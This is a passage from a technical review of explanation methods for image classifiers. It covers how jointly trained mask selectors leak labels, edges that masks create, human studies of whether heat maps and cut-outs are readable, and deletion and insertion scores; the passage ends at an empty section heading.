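Jethani and colleagues prove that the training objective favours masks that give away the answer. If the image fully determines the label, there are no more classes than pixels, and the penalty grows with every visible pixel, then the best solution keeps at most one pixel in each image.

The proof counts masks. The number of different masks with at most n visible pixels is

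Σᵢ₌₀ⁿ C(D, i)

where C(D, i) is the number of ways to choose i pixels out of D. For n = 1 the sum is D + 1, which is 785 for an MNIST image, and the code needs only ten. Since a one-pixel code already allows perfect predictions, a second pixel would increase the penalty without improving anything.

Selecting superpixels instead of pixels doesn't prevent the mask from giving away the class. If an image has 100 superpixels and the mask shows at most one, there are 101 possible masks, too few to give each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes its own. If the mask can show up to two, there are 5,051, which is enough.

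When the image leaves the label uncertain, a mask can also represent a list of probabilities, such as 70% for a 4 and 30% for a 9. On MNIST, there are 307,721 possible masks with at most two visible pixels, so the predictor could return that many different lists without using any pixel's brightness.

The lemma describes the best solution, but training may not find it. On MNIST, INVASE chose nearly the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to poor optimisation. They also built a control system, BASE-X, that trains its networks jointly and uses a different optimiser. BASE-X encoded some digits, including 1 and 7, with a few pixels or none.

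### Leaving out what decides the branch

A selection can also omit something important even when the predictor uses the visible values. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. If the patient's level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, heart imaging is the best guide to the risk. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. The selector can use the troponin level to choose which of the two to show, while hiding the level itself. The predictor can then infer whether the level is abnormal from which one is visible, so troponin never appears in the explanation.

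Their second lemma covers any label that depends on the inputs through a tree of this kind. If each branch ends in a different set of inputs, the best jointly trained solution leaves out every input that only decides which branch applies.

They tested this on three artificial datasets, each with eleven random inputs. In one, the label depends on inputs 1 and 2 if input 11 is negative, and on inputs 3 to 6 otherwise. Input 11 matters in every case, but the jointly trained methods selected it only 24% to 62% of the time across the three datasets. By the lemma, a fully optimised system with a penalty would never select it.

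*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) shows that the problem can occur even when every branch uses the same inputs. A selector can show input 11 when it is negative and hide it otherwise, and the predictor can learn that a hidden input 11 means "not negative". The selector then avoids the penalty for showing input 11 half the time, with no loss of accuracy. In their tests, INVASE selected input 11 in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%. With this one error corrected, INVASE would have found more than 99% of the relevant inputs, up from between 83% and 90%.

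### Training the predictor on random masks

Jethani and colleagues propose a test called EVAL-X, a separate classifier trained on randomly masked images. A coin flip determines whether each pixel stays, regardless of what the image shows. The mask therefore carries no information about the class, and the classifier can learn only from the visible values. With enough data and a flexible enough network, it outputs the true probability of each label given any set of visible pixels. A new classifier trained on the selector's own masks would not expose the problem, because it could learn the code too.

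REAL-X builds the test into its training. It trains a predictor on random masks, and trains a selector to find small sets of pixels from which that predictor can identify the label. The table gives accuracy on MNIST in per cent.

| Method | Own predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

L2X falls almost to chance. BASE-X and REAL-X use nearly the same optimiser and penalty, so the 30-point difference between them under EVAL-X is good evidence that joint training causes the leak. REAL-X also selected input 11 every time in the artificial tests.

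The chest X-ray task was to distinguish enlarged hearts from normal ones using selected squares of 16 by 16 pixels. L2X was 75.0% accurate with its own predictor but 54.0% under EVAL-X, where guessing would give about 50%. Jethani and colleagues report that REAL-X did better under EVAL-X than the other three methods.

Two radiologists then ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. This ranking measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

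Random masks make the predictor's task harder, because REAL-X's predictor must handle every possible subset of pixels, while a jointly trained predictor must handle only the masks its selector produces. In the artificial tests, 3% to 11% of the inputs REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with 1% to 3% for INVASE.

The coin flips also rarely produce the small masks that matter. On MNIST they leave 392 pixels visible on average, with a standard deviation of 14, so a mask with 50 visible pixels will practically never occur in training. The predictor has to extrapolate to such masks, and the selector can exploit its mistakes. This may explain why REAL-X's accuracy on MNIST is seven points higher under its own predictor than under EVAL-X, although both classifiers train on the same kind of random masks.

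EVAL-X has the same weakness, so the 11.4% for L2X isn't a precise estimate of what one pixel reveals. Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X against 2,048 separate models, one for each subset of the eleven artificial inputs, and found only slight underestimates. But with eleven inputs, coin flips produce every subset often, and training a separate model for each subset isn't possible with 784 pixels.

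### Explanations made for a chosen label

An explanation can also leak the answer through which evidence it shows, and training on random masks doesn't prevent this. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) finds this kind of leak in Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, SHAP (a method based on Shapley values) and other methods that produce a different map for each label.

Suppose a photograph shows a pointed ear that suggests a wolf and a curled tail that suggests a dog. Either patch alone makes its label 80% likely, and together they leave the odds even. If the explanation is for the correct label, it shows the tail when the animal is a dog and the ear when it is a wolf. A classifier that receives only the selected patch then always gives the correct label a probability of 80%, although the full photograph justifies only 50%. The increase comes from using the correct label to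 choose the patch.

Using the predicted label instead of the true one stops the true label from leaking on average, but the explanation can still make the prediction look too certain. In one of the paper's examples, a hospital note includes the words "denies chest pain". The full note might imply a 55% chance that the patient will be readmitted. An explanation for "readmitted" could drop the word "denies" and raise the apparent chance to 80%.

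The paper's remedy is to prefer subsets that preserve the whole list of probabilities. Its method SHAP-KL gives a subset S the value

v(S) = −KL( p(y | x) ‖ p(y | x_S) )

where the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, KL, measures how far the probabilities based on S are from those based on the full input. SHAP-KL then computes Shapley values from these subset values.

In the ear-and-tail example, either patch alone has a value of −0.22. Both together have a value of 0, as does an empty selection if dogs and wolves are equally common. Each patch therefore has a Shapley value of exactly zero, the same as a patch of sky. The method avoids exaggerating the evidence for either label by giving scores that don't show that the evidence conflicts.

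The experiments used heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital notes. When the maps were for the true label, many of the seven label-specific methods selected parts of the input that made that label more likely than the full input did. Errors in the evaluating classifier could also cause this increase. But SHAP-KL and its faster version, FastSHAP-KL, can't leak the true label on average, so any increase in their results must come from such errors, and it was smaller than with those methods.

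The remedy had less of an advantage with maps for the predicted label. The evaluation revealed the highest-scoring inputs first and averaged the log-probability of the true label, so a value closer to zero is better. On retinal photographs, FastSHAP-KL scored −1.400, integrated gradients −1.443 and REAL-X −1.879. On the notes, LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each input, scored −0.614 and SHAP-KL −0.618. REAL-X failed to train on the notes with any of five penalty settings. A map for one label is still useful for finding what would raise that label's probability, provided it isn't read as the balance of the evidence.

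### Filling the holes with ordinary values

Ellinson and colleagues keep joint training but try to hide the mask from the predictor. Their method, also called Hide&Seek, fills each hidden input with the value of that input in another, randomly chosen training example. A hidden temperature, for example, becomes another plausible temperature instead of 0, so the predictor can't easily tell it is a replacement. The mask is soft, and an input counts as selected if its mask value is above 0.5. The size penalty starts near zero and grows during training, so the networks learn to predict before they have to select fewer inputs.

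In the artificial tests, Hide&Seek and REAL-X both had a median rate of 100% for selecting input 11. Hide&Seek took 5 seconds to train and produce explanations, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE. It was faster partly because it was smaller, with about 3,000 adjustable weights, compared with about 57,000 for REAL-X and about 100,000 for INVASE.

The paper argues that leakage would be impossible with a discrete mask and replacement values drawn to fit the visible ones, because the completed inputs would follow the same distribution as real inputs and the predictor couldn't distinguish them. However, the proof assumes that the set of visible values is fixed, whereas a selector chooses it after processing the input. For example, suppose a pixel is white in half of all images, and the selector keeps it only when it is white. When the pixel is black, its replacement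 is white half the time, so the predictor receives white in 75% of images instead of 50%.

A selector could use such shifts as a signal, for example by keeping only bright pixels for one digit and only dark ones for another. This code would be noisier than one based on pixel positions and would need many more pixels, so the method probably makes leakage much harder but not impossible. Ellinson and colleagues also tried an alternative, a statistical technique for generating replacements called *knockoffs*, and in discussing it they point out that a selector's choices depend on the data.

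Hide&Seek also draws each replacement separately, ignoring how inputs vary together. This worked well with the eleven artificial inputs, where Hide&Seek selected input 11 in 99.4% of cases even at a correlation of 0.9. Photographs are harder because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. A visible patch of fur would stand out against separately drawn pixels, which look like static, and the predictor could detect the outline of the mask. A generative model that fills the holes to match their surroundings would hide the outline better, but the model would have to be very good.

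The evidence on images is thin. Ellinson and colleagues trained Hide&Seek to distinguish MNIST 3s from 8s and judged the selected patches by eye. Hide&Seek and REAL-X both highlighted the left side, where an 8 has strokes that a 3 lacks. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't measure leakage. Hide&Seek's lead also shrank when the artificial data included 89 more irrelevant inputs. On one of the six datasets, its F1 score was 70, against 84 for INVASE. The F1 score combines the share of relevant inputs that a method selects with the share of its selections that are relevant.

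### Edges that were not in the photograph

A frozen classifier can't learn a code hidden in the masks, because its weights no longer change. But it already responds to edges and shapes, and a mask can create these in the image.

When a discrete mask blacks out part of a plain wall with a brightness of 200, it creates a step from 200 to 0 where the wall had no edge. The new edge could form the outline of a cup or a roof. Dabkowski and Gal say that every edit to an image introduces some evidence of its own. They show a mask that stops a classifier from recognising a tabby cat with changes almost too faint to see. Blurring the hidden areas instead of blacking them out reduces the risk, because a blurred plain wall still has a brightness of 200 and the mask leaves no edge there. But blur hides less, because it leaves large areas of colour in place.

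Kolek and colleagues measure the problem with a *hallucination score*:

score = edge pixels in the masked image that are not edges in the original / edge pixels in the original

If the original image has 2,000 edge pixels and the masked image has 400 new ones, the score is 0.2. In one example, applying an unrestricted mask to a photograph of a barn produced an image that contained a barn shape that the mask itself had created. The classifier had labelled the photograph correctly, and it gave the masked image the same label because of that shape.

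In a test with a ResNet18 and 500 ImageNet photographs, masks without a smoothness requirement had extremely high hallucination scores, while the smooth masks of Fong and colleagues scored close to zero. The unrestricted masks also did best on one measure that compares how much of the label's probability a mask preserves with how much information it keeps. A small mask may therefore preserve the label because of edges that the mask itself created.

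Smooth masks can't separate a thin pattern from its surroundings, such as a harp from the child playing it. ShearletX, Kolek and colleagues' method, avoids this problem by masking *shearlets* instead of pixels. Shearlets are small, elongated wave patterns of different sizes, positions and directions that add up to the image. A sharp edge requires strong shearlets even at very fine scales. Masking can only weaken shearlets, so it can't create a sharp edge where the image had none. The proof of this assumes idealised images with unlimited resolution. On real photographs, ShearletX's hallucination scores were slightly higher than those of smooth masks but far below those of unrestricted masks.

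ShearletX takes about five times as long to run as a smooth pixel mask. It can keep an object's outline while changing its colour, so its result isn't simply a set of visible pixels. The score counts only edges, so a low score doesn't rule out other evidence that the mask introduced.

### The same problems in soft masks

The unrestricted masks in the ShearletX experiment were soft, so soft masks can also create artificial edges. On the plain wall, a mask value that drops from 1 to 0.9 creates a step of 20. Spreading the drop over ten pixels reduces each step to 2, which is why smoothness helps. A discrete mask can't spread out the drop, so when the replacement value is black, it creates an edge wherever its border doesn't follow an existing edge, unless the image is already dark there.

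Making a mask smooth does little to stop a jointly trained system from using it as a code. A soft mask could place one blurry bright spot in any of ten positions, and the predictor could learn which digit each position stands for. The spot's brightness can also vary, so a soft mask can carry more signals than a discrete mask with the same number of positions. Soft masks can also omit an input that only decides the branch, because a predictor can recognise a value close to 0 as easily as one that is exactly 0.

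No predictor trains on an attribution map, so the map can't develop a code in this way. It can still favour the evidence for a chosen label, as most of the maps in *Don't be fooled* do.

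## Which explanation can people read and use?

The pixels an explanation leaves visible may be unrecognizable, or they may clearly show a dog without helping a person predict what the classifier will do with the next photograph. Testing for these two failures takes different experiments. For example, the radiologists who ranked REAL-X's selections judged whether the visible squares were enough for a diagnosis, which is weak evidence of whether they could have predicted the network's output.

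### Fifty-one pixels

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), Carter, Jain and colleagues tested whether people can read sufficient subsets of 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 photographs. They ranked each photograph's pixels with the backward search for sufficient input subsets, kept the top 5% (about 51 pixels) and replaced the rest with the dataset's average colour. Three networks trained on ordinary photographs classified 92.5%, 94.8% and 93.3% of these images correctly, within half a percentage point of their accuracy on the full photographs. When given a random 5% of pixels instead, the networks did no better than guessing.

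Four people then tried to classify 100 of the photographs, all of which the networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence. With 5% of the pixels visible, the people averaged 19.2% accuracy. Guessing would give 10%, and people score about 94% on full CIFAR-10 photographs. Colour probably explains why the four beat chance, since blue dots suggest a ship, a bird or an aeroplane.

Carter and colleagues call the networks' behaviour *overinterpretation*, which means finding strong evidence for a class in pixels that contain nothing a person would recognise as meaningful. The gap between people and networks seems huge partly because the search chose the pixels to suit one network. A second ResNet18, differing from the first only in its random starting weights and training run, classified the first one's subsets with 25.8% accuracy. Two other architectures reached 29.2% and 27.5%.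 These figures cover the whole test set, so they aren't strictly comparable with the 19.2%, but other networks evidently classified the subsets almost as poorly as people did.

Networks trained on the subsets classified them with 92.5% to 95.0% accuracy. Carter and colleagues conclude that the subsets contain real statistical patterns that hold across the dataset. Mask leakage could explain part of this result, because the search chose the pixels using the first network's prediction for the full photograph. Random pixels can't leak that prediction, and networks trained on a random 5% of pixels reached only 50% to 54%. That is still about five times the accuracy of guessing, so even a few scattered pixels carry considerable information about a CIFAR-10 photograph. Unlike the networks, the four people had no training images to learn from.

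### Faithful and unreadable at once

Training does not require a network's evidence to form a recognisable shape. Suppose a classifier has learned that photographs of ships are slightly bluer at 51 scattered positions, and it returns "ship" whenever their total blueness passes a cutoff. The faithful explanation is those 51 positions, but a person would see only scattered coloured dots, because people recognise objects by outlines and textures, which need neighbouring pixels. A mask showing the ship's hull would be easier to read, but it would be wrong because the classifier does not detect hulls.

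Carter and colleagues distrust methods that push explanations towards human expectations. On ImageNet, they found that an Inception v3 network needed an average of only 9% of the pixels for 90% confidence, and that these pixels were concentrated along the borders of the photographs. For a pizza, they were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky. An explanation designed to outline objects could easily have highlighted the pizza and the traffic light instead, and its users would have believed that the network worked as intended.

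An unreadable subset can be faithful in only a narrow sense, though. It shows that those pixels are enough for the network to predict the label, but the search selects pixels that favour the label and discards those that count against it. The CIFAR-10 networks were slightly more confident on the 5% subsets than on the full photographs, by 1 to 4 percentage points. Gupta and colleagues found that unrestricted searches also produce convincing masks for wrong labels, and that requiring smooth masks makes this less common. Smoothness therefore has a benefit besides making masks easier to read, although it can hide a network's use of scattered pixels.

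Another option is to change the classifier. Carter and colleagues averaged the outputs of several networks and found that the combined classifier needed larger sufficient subsets than its members did. This makes sense, because a subset that is sufficient for one network is rarely sufficient for the others. They also trained networks with a random fifth of the pixels missing from every image. For a ResNet18, this enlarged the sufficient subsets and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 95.2% to 94.2%, but raised accuracy on corrupted ones, such as noisy or blurred photographs, from 75.1% to 80.4%.

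Carter and colleagues treat larger subsets as more meaningful because people's accuracy rose steadily as more pixels became visible. But the four participants saw the same 100 photographs with 5%, then 30%, then 50% of the pixels visible, so familiarity may have improved their accuracy. They did not see the subsets from the improved classifiers.

### Smaller sets in newer networks

*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* compares 15 networks from five families on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. It uses ReX to find a small set of pixels that restores each network's original label. The table gives the range across the three networks in each family, with accuracy measured on the 500 photographs that have public labels.

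| Family | Average pixel set, share of image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 5.0% to 8.1% | 88.0% to 89.4% |
| EVA | 5.4% to 7.0% | 89.0% to 89.4% |
| ViT | 9.9% to 15.6% | 87.2% to 90.0% |
| ResNet | 13.4% to 14.4% | 82.8% to 84.2% |
| Inception | 23.0% to 25.0% | 80.0% to 84.0% |

Inception and ResNet are older convolutional designs. ConvNeXt is a modernised ResNet, ViT is the vision transformer, and EVA is a transformer that can exceed a billion parameters. The more accurate families tend to have smaller sets, which are harder to read because they leave a person less to look at. According to the paper, such small sets may not always work as explanations for people.

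It also calls the large networks "myopic" and suggests that they may be overfitting, but the evidence is inconclusive. ReX sets the hidden pixels to a constant value, so it finds a small set only when the network can still classify a nearly blank picture. The Inception networks may need more pixels because blank areas disrupt them more. Recognising a fox from a twentieth of the picture could even be a strength.

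The search method also affects the size. Carter and colleagues needed 9% of the pixels for an Inception v3, while ReX needed 24% for a network of the same design, even though ReX only had to restore the label and their search had to reach 90% confidence. The two experiments used different photographs, and Carter and colleagues could include only those that the network already classified confidently. But much of the difference is probably because their search can pick pixels from anywhere in the image, whereas ReX starts from rectangles.

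Different networks also rely on different parts of the image. The paper measures overlap between masks with the *Dice coefficient*, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the combined size of the two masks. The average coefficient between the best networks of each family ranged from 0.14 to 0.30. The lowest value, for EVA and Inception, partly reflects the sizes of their masks. A mask covering 5.4% of the image could lie entirely inside one covering 23%, and the coefficient would still be only 0.38. Even so, a user who learns to read one network's masks shouldn't expect another network's masks to look similar.

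The two papers disagree about whether subsets are smaller or larger for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones. Carter and colleagues found smaller subsets for misclassified images at every confidence threshold they tried. *I Am Big* found larger ones, by 2.6 percentage points of the image after allowing for differences between networks. The datasets, searches and stopping rules all differ, so either result may be right in its own setting. *I Am Big* proposes using subset size to flag doubtful predictions, but the difference is small and its direction may depend on the method, so the flag would need calibrating for each network.

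Even when people can easily see where an explanation's pixels are, the location may reveal little. In one example from the paper, a ConvNeXt and an EVA network had pixel sets of similar size and position for a photograph of a living room, but one network returned "television" and the other "home theater". A person who saw only the pixels couldn't have matched the labels to the pixel sets.

### Pixels, patches and regions

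Masks are easier to read if the search has to keep or remove larger units. The simplest unit is a fixed square patch. Shitole and colleagues use a 7 by 7 grid, in which each patch of a 224 by 224 photograph contains 1,024 pixels, enough to show an eye or part of a beak. But the grid is the same for every photograph, so its lines may cut an eye in half. Superpixels follow the visible edges, so a cut-out made of them tends to look like part of an object.

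Vandenhirtz and Vogt argue that the choice of unit also determines whether a mask removes any information. If half the pixels of a lawn are hidden, the other half still show a lawn. They tested this by training an ordinary classifier on photographs masked in an evenly spaced pixel pattern that did not depend on what the photograph showed. On ImageNet, hiding half of the pixels reduced accuracy from 71.22% to 70.66%. P2P scored 68.70% with about the same share visible. On CIFAR-10, hiding 80% of the pixels reduced accuracy by 1.2 points. The largest drop on any of their natural datasets was 2.6 points, on COCO-10 with 60% hidden.

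The evenly spaced mask has the opposite problem to Carter and colleagues' 51 pixels. A person could easily recognise a dog through a fine grid, but the mask would not show which part of the dog mattered. Accuracy on a sparse image is therefore weak evidence for a pixel mask, even when the image is easy to read. The mask has to do better than an arbitrary one of the same size.

Vandenhirtz and Vogt also measured *localisation*, the share of the visible area that falls on the object. A mask can score perfectly without covering the whole object. On each dataset, all the methods in the table kept the same share of pixels, and only P2P selected whole superpixels.

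| Method | COCO-10 | ImageNet-9 | BAM Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.5% | 38.5% | 22.9% |
| REAL-X | 33.3% | 56.1% | 71.2% |
| COMET | 36.4% | 63.7% | 82.9% |
| P2P | 47.0% | 69.3% | 83.0% |

P2P clearly leads on COCO-10, but a faithful mask on that dataset may show something other than the object, such as the pillows on a bed. On BAM Object, where the object is the only evidence for the label, COMET's soft pixel mask did as well as P2P. REAL-X differs from P2P in its training as well as its unit of selection, because it trains its predictor on random masks and then freezes it. Training P2P twice, once with superpixels and once with single pixels, would give a cleaner comparison.

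The way P2P draws its superpixels seems to matter little. When Vandenhirtz and Vogt replaced its superpixel algorithm with a different one, localisation fell from 47.0% to 46.9% on COCO-10 and from 69.3% to 67.7% on ImageNet-9.

The P2P paper doesn't test its masks on people. It supports its claim that they are readable with examples, including a large set chosen at random, which is fairer than the usual hand-picked figures. From these examples, the paper suggests that the classifier may use shortcuts, such as treating teddy bears as evidence for a bed, flowers for a vase, and a person facing the camera for a fish. It argues that such guesses would be much harder to make from scattered pixels, which is plausible. Each guess still needs a test, such as removing the teddy bear from the image to see whether the prediction changes.

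### What fixed regions hide

Regions chosen in advance limit what an explanation can show. If a classifier relies on a 20-pixel whisker, the smallest possible mask on the 7 by 7 grid shows 1,024 pixels, and may show 4,096 if the whisker crosses a corner where four patches meet. *I Am Big* objects that patch-based explanations are minimal only as combinations of patches and may contain many unnecessary pixels.

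Superpixels have the same problem, but less obviously. A superpixel around a fox's ear shows the ear's colour, texture and outline, although the classifier may have used only the colour. If a small watermark sits on a plain wall, the segmentation algorithm may merge the two, and the mask will show a large piece of wall. If a network relies on scattered pixels like those Carter and colleagues found, every region that contains them will also contain something recognisable, which the viewer will take to be the evidence.

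Built-in models such as P2P have this problem too. They hide the other regions from the predictor, but it can still rely on any pixels inside the visible regions.

*Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* replaces regions with words. It finds sufficient sets of superpixels, matches each superpixel to a similar photograph whose parts people have named, and reports a set such as head, wing and beak. On average over 158 classes, the matching named about 84% of segments correctly. Names are easy to read, but they add another layer of interpretation, and the vocabulary can exclude the real evidence. The paper left the background out of its rules about how parts are arranged, treating it as uninformative, although this reduced the share of photographs that the rules could account for. If a classifier recognised birds by the sky, such rules would omit its main evidence.

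### Predicting the model from heat maps

An explanation's usefulness is easier to measure than its readability, because a person's prediction of the classifier's output is either right or wrong. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) collected data from 1,150 people online. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, heat maps. They then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new photographs without heat maps. Hiding the heat maps during the test prevented participants from reading the answer off the explanation.

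Participants worked on one of three tasks. In the first, a classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow or grass behind them. In the second, it separated two families of leaves by details that non-botanists would hardly notice. In the third, it distinguished kit foxes from red foxes and was wrong on half of the photographs. Some participants saw no heat map, and others saw a map of visually striking areas that did not depend on the classifier. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions over the three tests, for three of the six methods. The gradient map is the one Simonyan and colleagues introduced, and SmoothGrad averages such maps over noisy copies of the photograph.

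| Task | No map | Unrelated map | Gradient map | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6 | 58.6 | 65.6 | 74.0 | 82.5 |
| Leaves | 75.2 | 76.7 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 82.6 |
| Foxes | 59.9 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 55.6 | 53.7 |

Grad-CAM helped most with the huskies, where a coarse blob over the snow is enough to show that the classifier relies on it. On the leaves, the finer gradient maps and SmoothGrad gave significant improvements, but Grad-CAM didn't. No method gave a significant improvement on the foxes.

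Colin and colleagues also scored each method for faithfulness with the deletion test. The scores didn't predict which methods helped people, and some of the best-scoring methods were among the least useful. A good deletion score therefore can't replace a user study. Faithfulness still matters, because people who understand an unfaithful map will learn the wrong rule from it.

They attribute the fox result to heat maps showing *where* the evidence is but not *what* it is. Learning that the classifier uses the ears is useless if both foxes have ears and the map doesn't show whether their shape, size or colour matters. They support this with the finding that heat maps helped less when the highlighted areas of the two classes looked more alike. But there were only three tasks, so some other difference between the tasks could explain the pattern. The fox classifier was also wrong half the time,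 and its errors may follow no rule simple enough to learn from 15 photographs.

### Catching the model's mistakes

Some users need to know whether to accept a particular answer. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) studied this with nearly 1,000 participants and four kinds of explanation. Two were heat maps, from Grad-CAM and BagNet, a classifier that adds up evidence from small areas. The other two, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, compare parts of the image with examples from the training photographs. Many of the photographs showed bird species, so that participants couldn't simply rely on what they already knew.

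In one task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another task, they saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with its explanation but without its label, and had to pick the correct one. Kim and colleagues give 40% as an example of participants' accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.

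This is roughly what we would expect if the explanations for different species all point to the bird, since a heat map over the wing looks sensible whether the prediction is right or wrong. Participants still liked having explanations. They said they would switch to a model without them only if it were about 6% to 11% more accurate, which is a large gap given how often the explanations failed to expose an error.

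### Several sufficient subsets in one graph

Shitole and colleagues designed their *structured attention graph* to show combinations of patches. The top of the graph shows up to three of a photograph's minimal sufficient sets of patches, chosen to overlap as little as possible. Below each set, the graph shows versions with one patch removed and the classifier's confidence in each. It continues removing patches one at a time until the confidence falls below 40%. For a goldfinch, one branch might start with the head and wing at 95%, then show 90% without part of the wing and 45% without the beak. The viewer learns that the beak matters in this combination, and the other branches show which combinations work without it.

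Sixty engineering students, split into three groups, took part in the main study. Each student answered ten questions about ImageNet photographs. For each question, they saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and chose the one they thought the classifier would more confidently give the original label. They answered first without an explanation and then with a graph, a Grad-CAM map or a map from another method, I-GOS. Students averaged 8.6 out of 10 with the graph, 5.3 with Grad-CAM and 5.4 with I-GOS, compared with an expected score of 5 from guessing.

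*From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a later summary of the work, reports that students' accuracy rose from 57% without an explanation to 86% with the graph. Both kinds of heat map lowered accuracy slightly, though not significantly, perhaps because they drew attention to a single region. Students with the graph were also more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, while students with heat maps were about equally confident either way.

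The task suits the graph very well, because it is about how the classifier responds to combinations of patches, and the graph displays those responses. Students could even click on one of the two options to highlight the parts of the graph that overlapped with it. The study is strong evidence that heat maps don't show how a classifier responds to combinations, as we'd expect from the AND and OR classifiers. It doesn't show that the graph would help anyone predict the label of a new photograph, which is what Colin and colleagues tested. The graph also took longer to read.

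A follow-up with 40 more students comes closest to testing cut-outs. Half saw only the sufficient subsets at the top of the graph, with highlighting, and the other half saw the whole graph without highlighting. Both groups scored significantly lower than students who saw the whole graph with highlighting. The graph without highlighting still did significantly better than either heat map, but Shitole and colleagues report no such result for the subsets alone. Knowing that three sets of patches are each sufficient apparently leaves people unsure what happens when half of one set is removed.

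### Heat maps against cut-outs

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare heat maps directly with cut-outs, although one may exist. Three studies come close.

In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), participants tried to identify the object in 20 ImageNet photographs from an explanation. The study compared four methods and limited how much of the photograph each could reveal, so that none gained from showing more. But every participant saw the heat map and the masked image together, so it is unclear which one helped. Naming the object also tests whether people can read the mask, not whether it is faithful. If a classifier relied on the snow behind a husky, a mask that faithfully showed the snow would do badly.

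*Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) gave users a slider to grow or shrink a discrete mask. The mask replaced the heat map's colours, because showing both made the photograph hard to see. The design is appealing because it turns one ranking of pixels into a series of cut-outs. However, the interactive version changed both the display and the user's control over it, so a comparison with an ordinary heat map can't separate the effects of the two changes.

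*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) showed 65 graduate students with computer vision experience gradient maps from three differently trained versions of a network. The students rated whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. The study compares heat maps only with one another, and the ratings measure plausibility. People can be satisfied with the explanation of a wrong answer, as the 60% figure from Kim and colleagues shows.

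The procedure of Colin and colleagues would make a direct test fairly simple. One group would study heat maps, and another would study cut-outs made from the same ranking. The researchers would first check that the classifier still gives each cut-out the original label. Both groups would then predict the classifier's answers for new photographs. Cut-outs might do better on the huskies, because a lone patch of snow that the classifier labels "wolf" is hard to misread. They would probably do no better on the foxes, since a cut-out of an ear doesn't show what about the ear matters.

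## How can a map and a mask be scored on the same test?

Scoring a heat map and a discrete mask on the same test requires converting one into the other, usually by turning the heat map into a series of discrete masks. The deletion and insertion scores, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced with RISE, work this way.

### From a map to a curve

The software first sorts the pixels by their scores and then ignores the scores. The top pixels form the first mask, the second mask adds the next few, and so on until the mask covers the whole image. Each mask contains all the earlier ones. The classifier then runs on every masked image, and averaging its probabilities for the label gives the area under a curve:

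deletion = (1/N) · Σₖ f(image with the k-th mask hidden)

insertion = (1/N) · Σₖ f(image with only the k-th mask visible)

Suppose a photograph is divided into five patches and the classifier assigns "dog" a probability of 0.90. The heat map gives the ear 0.9, the muzzle 0.6, the chest 0.3, the lawn 0.1 and the sky 0.05.

| Step | Patch added to the mask | Probability with the mask hidden | Probability with only the mask visible |
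|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ear | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | muzzle | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | chest | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 4 | lawn | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 5 | sky | 0.00 | 0.90 |

The deletion score is the average of the third column, 0.19, and the insertion score is the average of the fourth, 0.79. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Ranking the patches in the opposite order would give a deletion score of 0.61 and an insertion score of 0.37.

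Many papers call the two removal orders *MoRF* (most relevant first) and *LeRF* (least relevant first). MoRF is the same as deletion, and LeRF produces the same pictures as insertion if both use the same replacement value. RISE uses different values for deletion, which ends with a black image, and insertion, which starts from a blurred one. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) describes two variants of insertion, the accuracy and softmax information curves, which blur the starting image segment by segment.

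These scores depend only on the order of the map's values, not on their magnitudes. A map with values of 0.21, 0.20, 0.19, 0.18 and 0.17 would score just as well in the example, although it suggests that the sky matters nearly as much as the ear.

Two maps can get the same insertion score but perform very differently as soft masks. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) compares its method, AHA, with MDA, which searches for the best ordering of patches in each photograph. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, both had an insertion score of 0.611. But when the maps were used as soft masks on a black background, the label's probability fell by an average of 48.7% with MDA and 15.9% with AHA. This second measure has its own weakness, because a map with a value of 1 everywhere would leave the photograph unchanged and get a perfect score.

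### One mask gives one point

A discrete mask that keeps the ear and muzzle corresponds to a single row of the table. The probability is 0.80 with only the masked-in patches visible and 0.20 with them hidden. Drawing a whole curve requires ordering the two patches inside the mask and then the three outside it, which can be done in twelve ways. If the muzzle alone gives a probability of 0.30, revealing it before the ear lowers the insertion score from 0.79 to 0.75, even though the mask is the same.

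Some methods already produce a ranking of image regions, such as the soft values before thresholding or the order in which a backward search removed the patches. The insertion and deletion scores of SEAMS, for example, come from its soft mask values. Such scores evaluate the ranking behind the mask, not the cut-out a user would see.

*Why do These Match?* (2019) applied both tests to networks that judge how similar two images are. A mask-optimising method tended to produce the most compact regions but scored lower than the other approaches. One possible reason is that the pixels outside such a region all have nearly the same value, which would make most of the ranking arbitrary.

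### Comparing at equal area

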